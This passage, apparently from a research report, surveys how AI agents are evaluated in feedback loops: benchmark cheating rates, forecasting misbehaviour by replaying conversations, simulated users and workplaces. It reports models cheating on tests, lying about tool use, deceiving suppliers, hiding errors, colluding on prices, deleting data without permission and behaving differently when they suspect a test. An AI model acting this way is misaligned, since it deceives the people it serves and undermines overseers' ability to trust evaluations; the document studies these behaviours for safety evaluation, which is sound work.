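Park and Choi also tried returning only the decision to accept or reject, without the number of signups. The average final result was 110.0 instead of 113.0. By contrast, extra information helped a lot in Gallego's apple game. The difference may arise because the website software undid every bad change, while Gallego's models always continued from their latest program.

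The study was small, with one agent model and three runs per setting, and the visitors followed a simple formula based on four features of the website. Measured signups are also only a proxy. The agent raised them by removing email verification, a change the stronger model rejected because it would let in unverified users.

### A cheating rate describes a model in a particular loop

On the conflicting bug tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated slightly more often than o3 when the models could not ask for help (54% versus 49%) and slightly less often when they could (9% versus 12%). Both differences could be due to chance. But if one lab had tested GPT-5 without the option to ask for help and another had tested o3 with it, their published rates would have differed by 42 percentage points, almost entirely because of the difference in feedback loops.

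*OWE-Bench* (2026), which covers long engineering tasks with hidden grading, found attempts to exploit the task or its grader in only 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. This low rate doesn't contradict the frequent cheating in *CheatBench*, which was designed to measure cheating and used different tasks.

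The two benchmarks also count differently. *OWE-Bench* counts trials, while *CheatBench* counts a software task as positive if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt. An agent that cheats in 5% of attempts would score 5% when trials are counted and 19% when tasks are counted, assuming four independent attempts per task.

Anyone who publishes a cheating rate should therefore describe the loop that produced it: the exact instructions, what the agent could read and change, what feedback it received and how often, and whether it had an honest way to stop. The kind of shortcut also matters, as the planted hacks in Hack-Verifiable TextArena showed, and so does how any simulated user behaves. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents choose how often to check their score on a public test set before time runs out. A report on such a test should include how many checks each agent made, because the time limit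 alone does not determine the number of rounds.

No evaluator can test every combination of source, form, accuracy and timing, so it is sensible to start with the feedback the model will receive in use and then change one feature at a time. For the hotel's agent, the first version might use the twenty incomplete tests, the second might add a wrong test, and the third might also let the agent report that a test is wrong. If the agent cheats in the second version but reports the error in the third, the hotel can reduce the risk of cheating by letting its agent report wrong tests in use.

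## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

A company with a popular chatbot can test its next model on records of real conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for doing this, called deployment simulation, to predict before a new model's release how it will behave afterward. The company takes conversations that people had with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. For chatbots, this is a fixed-history test, because nothing the new model writes affects its inputs. If the forecasts are accurate, they are the strongest challenge to the argument that static tests miss what happens in a feedback loop.

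### From an old conversation to a forecast

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the older model. They delete everything after each chosen message, and the new model then writes the next reply, using software that resembles the real product.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each kind already listed, another language model grades each new reply as an example or not. The share of replies that are examples is the forecast rate. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the actual rate with the forecast.

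Suppose a user asked the older model to plan a weekend in Lisbon, complained that the hotel was too expensive, received a second plan and then asked whether the new hotel had a room free that night. The simulation keeps this whole conversation, including both of the older model's plans, and the new model answers the last question. It might admit that it can't check, or it might claim to have checked and invent a result, which the graders would count as "lying about tools". In either case the simulation ends before the user can respond.

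Williams and colleagues write X → Y when a new model X answers conversations that people had with an older model Y. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2. They use the rate of a misbehaviour in X → Y to forecast its rate when X is in use. In the earlier formula for the gap between a static score and the deployment rate, Q is then the histories that the older model produced, which they hope resemble P, the histories that the new model will produce.

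The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts mostly concern ordinary chat.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate speech or help with violence, and most of the others involve some form of deception. The researchers also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. The reported median error is a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or about 7.

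Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so anyone who knew roughly which were common would also get a high correlation.

A harder task is to predict whether a given misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with the difficult prompts that OpenAI already used in safety tests, which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine kinds of harmful content across three releases. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

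Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so they could not predict a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation is right on 9 of 10 predictions and the difficult prompts on 7. The simulation's three correct predictions on extremism may also be partly luck, because it forecast only one or two cases per 100,000 replies.

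The simulation did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It came closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were right. The table shows some of the largest successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
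|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts the model's reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that lies about tools would triple was almost exactly right. The simulation also predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched for something. The rate of calculator hacking instead tripled, so that forecast was wrong by a factor of 21.

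The overall comparison depends heavily on single categories. Without the invented facts in the first row, the simulation would have beaten the assumption of no change, but without the lies about tools, it would have lost by much more.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but this division favours the simulation in the first group, because assuming no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 there. Nobody knows before a release which categories will be in that group.

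The researchers registered only their first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. Six weeks later, after improving their software but before looking at the real rates, they registered a second set. They later found two mistakes in their analysis, and correcting them made the simulation look worse on both comparisons. It had estimated rates better than the difficult prompts in 8 of 9 categories, but after the corrections it did so in 6.

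### Unfaithful environments and borrowed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the software around the model differs from the real product, or because the replayed conversations differ from those the new model will have. Williams and colleagues separated these errors with a third measurement, 5.4 → 5.4, in which GPT-5.4 responded to real conversations that people had already had with it.

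If 5.4 → 5.4 produces a different rate from real use, the environment causes the difference, because the model and the conversations are the same. Any further difference between 5.4 → 5.4 and 5.4 → 5.2 comes from the borrowed conversations, since nothing else has changed. The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel and a good forecast can hide them. Suppose a misbehaviour occurs 40 times in 100,000 replies in real use, 20 times in 5.4 → 5.4 and 30 times in 5.4 → 5.2. The environment halves the rate and the borrowed conversations raise it by half, so the final forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.33.

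The environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error across the 20 categories would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was software that generated replies differently from the live product. They have since fixed it.

This result matters most for the argument against static tests. GPT-5.4's own conversations contain its earlier replies and its users' reactions to them, while the borrowed ones contain GPT-5.2's. Comparing 5.4 → 5.2 with 5.4 → 5.4 therefore comes close to measuring how much a model's own feedback loop changes how often it misbehaves in its next reply. For these two models and these categories, the loop changes that rate by a factor of 2.5 at most, unless a change in what people were asking about cancelled part of the effect.

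The topics people ask about change over time. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues conclude that conversations from the last few weeks may be a better basis for forecasts than their longer samples.

OpenAI used early versions of the method before publishing the study. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and warned of significant biases in some estimates. By the time of GPT-5.6, the software had changed too much for OpenAI to fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI did run GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations and still found a median error of 1.5 from the environment alone.

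For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, OpenAI therefore compared a simulation of the new model with one of GPT-5.5. Errors that affect both simulations equally cancel out in this comparison. From it, OpenAI predicted, for instance, that false claims to have finished a task would become about 30% less common.

### Behaviour that nobody had listed

Calculator hacking also gave the method its main success. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI knows of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT conversations across these releases. The researchers later audited a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have exposed the behaviour before release, without anyone writing a test for it.

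One success is weak evidence of how many new behaviours an audit would miss. Williams and colleagues assume that an audit detects any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the simulation's rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would have produced only three or four examples in roughly 200,000 conversations. An unfaithful environment can therefore hide a new behaviour as well as distort the rate of a known one.

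OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. OpenAI still uses adversarial tests for these rare harms.

### Whether the conversations look like a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. To check whether replayed conversations are recognisable as tests, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or a test. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 had written the replies.

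| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Model reasons about how it is graded or monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 0.8–76% |

The traditional tests included competition mathematics, programming benchmarks and tests for scheming. The classifier seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests often came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

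The simulated conversations in this comparison used 5.2 for both the earlier replies and the new one. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from a different model, so this comparison can't show whether a new model would notice that the replies attributed to it aren't in its own style.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent's reply can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, databases and online services, whereas a chatbot's reply may need no tools. OpenAI can't restore all of these systems to their state on the day of the original conversation, and it can't safely give an unreleased model access to live ones. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the result of each command.

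They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex. The simulator had four aids:

- the original session, so that a command the older model had also run could return the same result, including any temporary failure;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could actually run commands;
- a searchable collection of commands and results from other sessions;
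- access to online services that allowed it to read but not change anything.

To measure realism, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the judge was not easy to fool.

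The simulated sessions of GPT-5.4 also had misalignment rates close to those in real sessions, which realistic-looking endings alone would not guarantee.

Later results were slightly worse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge picked the simulated ending 42% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Both evaluations used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and it may be better than GPT-5.4 at spotting a fake. Newer models may also take paths that the older model never took, where the original session helps the simulator less.

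Simulated sessions have nonetheless produced at least one forecast that monitoring later supported. They suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its employees used the model.

The simulation for GPT-6 Astra covered 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for behaviour this severe, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original sessions came from several models, so it is unclear whether the simulation looked artificial or Astra is quicker to suspect a test. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

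This version of the method is only partly static, because the user's messages are fixed but the tool results depend on the agent's commands. The success of simulated coding sessions is therefore evidence for running closed loops, even though OpenAI scores only one turn.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private records, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to share what they wrote in exchange for free access to older models. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

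Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the errors in these forecasts were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour connected to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools, as for other kinds. About two thirds of their WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Graders did somewhat worse still when they could not see the models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see.

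They also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 of the conversations and ranked the models by how often a judge found a problem. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented multi-turn conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

A single-reply test that ranks models much as Petri does won't necessarily reveal the rarer failures for which Petri uses several turns. Sheahan and Carroll suspect that common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, may drive much of Petri's overall score. And if newer models are better in most respects, almost any two tests will rank them similarly.

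### How far one reply can go

Deployment simulation weakens the general argument, which implies that conversations produced by one model may be a poor guide to another's behaviour. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary chat, they were a fairly good guide. Williams and colleagues also simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. An evaluator who wants to know how often a chatbot will invent facts next month probably gains more from a realistic environment than from extra turns.

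The replay results are much weaker evidence for single-turn tests with invented prompts. The recorded conversations already contain a feedback loop, because real users had read the older model's replies and reacted to them. Millions of people had already produced these histories, so OpenAI did not have to work out which ones would arise. A developer without a similar model in use has no such records, and existing records may no longer apply if the new model has new tools or attracts a different kind of user.

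An accurate forecast also doesn't show whether bad replies cluster in the same conversations, because the graders looked only at the final reply, both in the simulation and in the real conversations used to check it. Suppose that 10,000 conversations of ten replies each contain 35 bad replies. These could be spread over 35 conversations, or seven conversations could contain five each. The forecast would be equally accurate in both cases, but the second pattern might mean that the model gets worse once it has started to misbehave, as the agents in Hack-Verifiable TextArena did after their first look at the answer.

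Some harm might not show up in any single reply. A chatbot could encourage a user's unrealistic business plan a little more each day without writing anything a grader would flag. The simulation and the check after release would both miss this, so their results would agree.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not capture how a user and a model adapt to each other. The 5.4 → 5.4 conversations include some of that adaptation, but they came from a two-week period that began a week after GPT-5.4's release. They would therefore show little of how users slowly learn what a new model will let them do, or come to depend on it over months.

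The finding about extra turns is hard to weigh because the researchers give no figures for it. Simulating more turns requires a simulated user, which adds its own errors, and any small gain would have been hard to see when the environment was causing errors of up to a factor of 21. The experiments also tested whether more turns improve estimates of how often a behaviour occurs per reply. Extra turns might still improve estimates of how many conversations go wrong, or of which ones do. In *TurnFlow*, borrowed conversations barely changed the average pass rate but often reversed the verdict on scenarios where two models disagreed.

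The tracked categories also don't include in-context reward hacking. OpenAI classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking, but GPT-5.1 already had this behavior when it was released, so a single suitable request could trigger it. The same is true of the chatbot that manipulated gameable users. Replay may miss an agent that cheats only after its own honest attempts fail, because the replayed conversations contain the older model's failures, which may not resemble the new model's.

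OpenAI still runs tests in which a simulated user reacts to the model over long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, because it says these can reveal problems that may emerge only in long exchanges. In these tests, 97.7% of GPT-5.4's replies about self-harm were safe, compared with 86.8% of GPT-5.5's. The drop was much smaller on difficult single-reply prompts about self-harm, from 98.7% to 95.9%. The two tests use different conversations, and the simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so the users' reactions may not be the cause of the difference. But a developer who had looked only at the single replies would have had less reason to investigate.

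## Simulated users and simulated workplaces

A developer without millions of recorded conversations can build an artificial environment for its agent instead. Researchers have built simulated customers, offices and markets. These close the feedback loop, but their responses come from rules the designers wrote or from another language model. The results therefore apply to real use only if the environment responds much as the real one would.

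### How to build an environment that responds

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions under incomplete information. At any moment the environment is in some state s, which can include facts that the agent doesn't see. When the agent takes an action a, two probabilities govern what happens:

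P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the state becomes s′

O(o | s, a), the probability that the agent observes o

A reward function also gives the action a score. The agent chooses its next action from its history of observations, actions and rewards.

Suppose the hotel wants to test an agent that answers complaints about wrong invoices. The state contains the bookings, what each guest has paid, and how patient each guest is. The agent can't look up a guest's patience. A guest who paid €120 too much writes that the bill looks high. If the agent refunds the money, ordinary code can update the accounts exactly. If the agent offers a €30 voucher instead, the guest might accept it or complain again. To simulate that response, the designer needs either a rule, such as a 40% chance that an impatient guest accepts, or a language model that plays the guest.

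A grader then inspects the final state. It can check whether the guest got €120 back, while the agent sees only whether the guest stopped writing. A grader that counted closed complaints would pass an agent that gives guests vouchers instead of refunds. The simulated guest's behavior matters just as much, because if guests in the test never accept a voucher, the agent can't learn during the run that vouchers end complaints, and the test may not reveal that it would exploit this.

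Li and colleagues distinguish environments made of explicit rules from those in which a neural network generates the responses. Rules are more reliable but cover only what the designer foresaw, while a neural network can respond to almost anything. Many tests combine the two. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer of an airline or online shop, while code maintains the database. According to Li and colleagues, researchers have good methods for checking that an environment works correctly but have studied fidelity much less.

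### Users that drift and users that don't react

A language model playing the user can respond to anything the agent writes, but it can also change the task. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which grades the simulated users in τ-bench-style tests instead of the agents, lists three ways this happens: the user gives away information, invents facts or stops too early. For example, a simulated hotel guest makes the agent's job too easy by volunteering the exact refund due, and may make it impossible by inventing a second booking. In both cases, the grader would record an ordinary pass or fail.

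A script prevents this but can't respond to what the agent has done, so *TurnFlow* and *UserSWE* script some parts of the user's behavior and let others depend on the agent.

Longer instructions don't reliably solve the problem. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) gave simulated users detailed profiles of real people. As the researchers added more kinds of information to a profile, the simulators followed fewer of its instructions about how to interact, such as how thoroughly to answer questions. Even a simulated user that follows its instructions perfectly may not resemble a person. *UserProxyBench* measures only whether the simulator keeps to its role, so a high score isn't evidence of realism.

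### People and simulated users on the same tasks

Researchers can measure how realistic a simulated user is by replacing it with a person and leaving everything else unchanged. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for all 165 tasks in τ-bench. They recruited 451 people to play the customers, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

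The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It had a higher success rate with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. An evaluator using the most favorable simulator would have seen 22 failures per 100 conversations instead of 36, and so missed more than a third of the failures. The agent's success rate was below 63.6% with four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or behave like humans, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions.

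The simulators made the task easier in several ways. They tended to give complete information early and to stay polite when the agent made mistakes. The table shows the percentage of user messages that had each feature, for people and for GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

| Feature of the user's message | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
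| Changes strategy | 8.4 | 19.1 |

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct these differences by describing them to the simulator, GPT-5-mini, in a trial on 50 tasks. Some features of its messages became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale, and its success rates matched the human ones less closely. This was a small trial of one prompt, so a better prompt might still work.

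In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found errors in both directions. They ran a GPT-4o agent five times on each τ-bench shopping task, with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five, and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

The simulated success rate on these tasks averaged 50% because of how the researchers chose them. The rate with American participants was close, at 45.2%, but within a level of difficulty the two rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

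Some of this pattern is probably a statistical artefact. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Tasks that the agent failed five times are therefore often a little easier than they seem, and tasks that it passed five times are often a little harder. Repeating the runs with the same simulated user would have shown how much of the gap this explains.

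The human average also hid large differences between people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the 33.4% comes from only 22 people. No single simulated customer could match both groups. The agent's score also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, it scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

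Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged who was at fault. The agent alone was to blame in 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people, where the user was usually the cause. A developer who relied on the simulation would work on how the agent carries out instructions, but having the agent check what the customer wants might help more.

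However, the participants in both studies were acting out instructions. A participant who overlooks a line on the instruction sheet will ask for the wrong thing, and the grader will mark the agent's work as a failure. Real customers can also be unclear or forgetful, but they don't have to learn what they want from a sheet. The lower success rates with people may therefore partly reflect the role-play.

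The grader also has problems. τ-bench counts a conversation as a success only if the final database matches the expected one. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people rated 70.6% of the official failures as successes, and 33% of the official successes as failures or only partial successes. Overall, their ratings differed from the official grades in about 47% of conversations. Neither the ratings nor the grades are clearly right, since the grader may reject an acceptable alternative and a customer can't see whether the agent changed the database.

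*SimulatorArena* reports more favorable results, partly because it requires less of the simulator. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine AI assistants for mathematics tutoring or for writing documents. They then tested whether simulated users would produce a similar ranking of the assistants. For each task, they divided the conversations by assistant and by difficulty or document type into 27 groups, and correlated the average ratings.

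| | Tutoring | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings, basic simulator | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with human ratings, simulator with a user profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Words per message, basic simulator | 90 | 124 |
| Words per message, simulator with a user profile | 24 | 58 |
| Words per message, people | 16 | 33 |

The profiles described things like what a student understood and how long the student's messages were. Another language model had extracted these profiles from the same real conversations that the simulated ones were compared against. The gain therefore shows how well a simulator can imitate users whose conversations the evaluator already has. For a product with no users yet, the basic simulator's performance may be a better indication of what an evaluator can expect.

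A correlation is also unaffected by errors that shift every assistant's score equally. If simulated users made all nine assistants look two points better, the ranking would not change. Such an error is harmless when choosing the best assistant, but it matters a great deal when measuring whether an assistant misbehaves in 1% or 10% of conversations.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise in which evaluators compare agents broadly with simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the main conclusions hold.

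### A year of running a vending machine

Customer service conversations are short, but some simulations run for thousands of messages. The best known is *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which an agent runs a vending machine business. It can send emails, search for products and check its balance itself, but it instructs a second agent to do physical work such as stocking the machine. Each action moves the simulated clock forward.

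*Vending-Bench 2* is the current version of a vending machine simulation from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. The agent starts with $500 and runs the business for one simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers reply to the agent, customers complain, and sales depend on its prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. The run ends if the agent can't pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

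The instructions tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. The balance is therefore a proxy objective, and the score does not discourage the agent from raising it dishonestly. Finding out how the agent made the money requires reading the trajectory.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

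In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 asked its supplier to cut the price of a soda from $1.35 to $1.00, and the supplier refused. Thirteen steps later, it falsely told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. On day 200 of a run, the model multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices.

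The first of these lies depended on a feedback loop, since the model used a refusal that its own request had produced. To write a fixed-history test for it, an evaluator would have had to think of the refusal, the second supplier and the temptation to combine them. Grok 4.7 showed another kind of loop. When suppliers sent a shipment twice by mistake, it hid the fact and wrote in its notes that it should do so as a policy later.

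Andon Labs also lets several models run competing vending machines at the same location. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus.

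Models from the same company can differ a lot in how often they collude. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, according to Andon Labs, while its successor Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

The water incident also shows how the environment shapes conduct. Real customers would not all switch machines to save one cent, so the simulation probably rewarded undercutting too strongly. The simulated management never intervened, whatever the models reported, so little deterred them from forming a cartel. In a test with occasional fines, the models might misbehave less or hide their misconduct better.

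Andon Labs based the difficulties in *Vending-Bench 2* on its experience with real vending machines, which supports the benchmark's realism. But real people also do things that designers don't expect. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), one real machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated its AI into giving away the whole stock.

Simulated profits may not carry over to real businesses either. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up businesses and run them in the real world. Eight of the businesses it lists had made no more than four sales each and had lost between $18 and $503. GPT-6 Sol earned an average of $14,428 in the vending simulation. This comparison isn't a fair test of the simulation, because a vending machine comes with a location and passing customers, while a new business has to find its own.

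A model that recognizes a test can also distort the results. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on posts by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was being tested and recalled details of the paper about the test. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and placed only small orders, so it missed bulk discounts. It came twelfth, although Andon Labs says caution explains only part of this.

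### Testers that search for failures

A simulated customer in *Vending-Bench 2* complains when something has gone wrong, as a real one might. Other programs converse with a model to make it fail. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sort methods for producing such conversations into three families in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*. The first writes messages in advance, without contact with the tested model. The second uses earlier contact with the model. For example, a language model may read the conversation so far and write the next message. The third tries messages on the tested model, observes which ones cause the failure and learns to write more like them.

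Their own method, EMBER, belongs to the third family. It trains a language model to act as the tester, using reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. The tester earns a reward when the tested model shows the chosen behavior. The tester first picks a general strategy, then writes a message that carries it out. Huang and colleagues had to add a penalty for repetition because the tester otherwise sent the same message in every turn.

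They tried to produce three failures: admitting to a mistake after giving a correct answer, failing to use information from earlier in the conversation, and complying with a harmful request. Methods of the third family, using a few thousand queries to the tested model, succeeded in 45%, 19% and 77% of attempts on average, respectively. Static tests from existing benchmarks found few failures or none. Newer models had nearly perfect scores on one such test, but the tester that searched for failures still found some in them. This is good evidence that a model can do well on a static test and still have failures that are fairly easy to find.

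The failure rate found by a tester that searches for failures doesn't show how common those failures are in real use. In the earlier formula for a static score, Q(h) is the share of the test given to history h. A searching tester changes Q to make the score as bad as possible, whereas a realistic simulation tries to bring Q close to the mix of histories in real use. Suppose a model wrongly admits to a mistake in 45% of conversations with the tester, but only one real conversation in a thousand contains that kind of pressure. If the model fails only under such pressure, the real rate is 45 in 100,000 conversations.

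Developers therefore need a search to repair weaknesses before attackers find them, and a realistic environment to learn what will happen to ordinary users. They can't learn the latter by making the tester more persistent.

Automated auditors such as Anthropic's Petri partly simulate both users and workplaces. Someone gives the auditor, itself a language model, a short description of a situation to explore. The auditor then plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls, and continues until it has enough evidence or reaches a limit on turns. It can also go back to an earlier point and try a different message, whereas a real user who did this would still remember the first attempt. A second model reads the transcript and scores it for conduct such as deception or flattery.

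When Anthropic released Petri in 2025, it reported that models sometimes tried to expose supposed wrongdoing by the organization they worked for even when the conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. A benchmark writer would be unlikely to write a question about that, so the case shows what an improvising auditor can add. But the auditor invented the whole workplace, and how often a behavior appears in such audits depends on the situations people asked the auditor to explore.

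Anthropic's recent audits also leave doubts about realism. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, an analysis of the model's internal workings suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model's conduct better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit's results for the effect.

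### Effects on people

A chatbot can change what people believe and how they judge things, and these changes affect what they ask it later. Simulated users can't test this part of the feedback loop, even if their conversations are perfectly realistic. When a simulated user says the chatbot has persuaded it, this shows only how a language model writes such a person's lines, so researchers have to study real people to learn how much they change.

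Glickman and Sharot (2025) studied simple judgements, such as whether a group of faces looked mostly happy or mostly sad. An AI system trained on slightly biased human answers exaggerated the bias, and people who then worked with the system became more biased. Çögenli (2026) summarizes the study in *Socioduality*, writing that participants internalized the biased judgements and that repeated interaction amplified them. A test of the AI system alone could have measured its bias but not the change in the people who used it.

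Experiments on people need careful comparisons too. Suppose one chatbot covertly argued against people's political views whenever politics came up over several weeks, and barely changed their opinions, while another argued openly in a single conversation and changed opinions a lot.

Such a result would be reassuring about that particular kind of covert influence. But it wouldn't show that one conversation is more powerful than many, because the chatbots would also differ in other ways. The covert one would hide its aim and have to wait for the topic to come up, while the other would be open about its aim and could spend a whole conversation on the topic. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers could compare one open conversation with a series of equally open ones, and measure opinions after the same delay.

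## Belief in simulation and tests that reached real systems

A designer who can't make a simulated website respond like a real one could let the agent use the real one. The responses would then be realistic, but the agent could harm outsiders through the very conduct the test is meant to detect. A simulation protects outsiders, but the model may notice it and behave differently.

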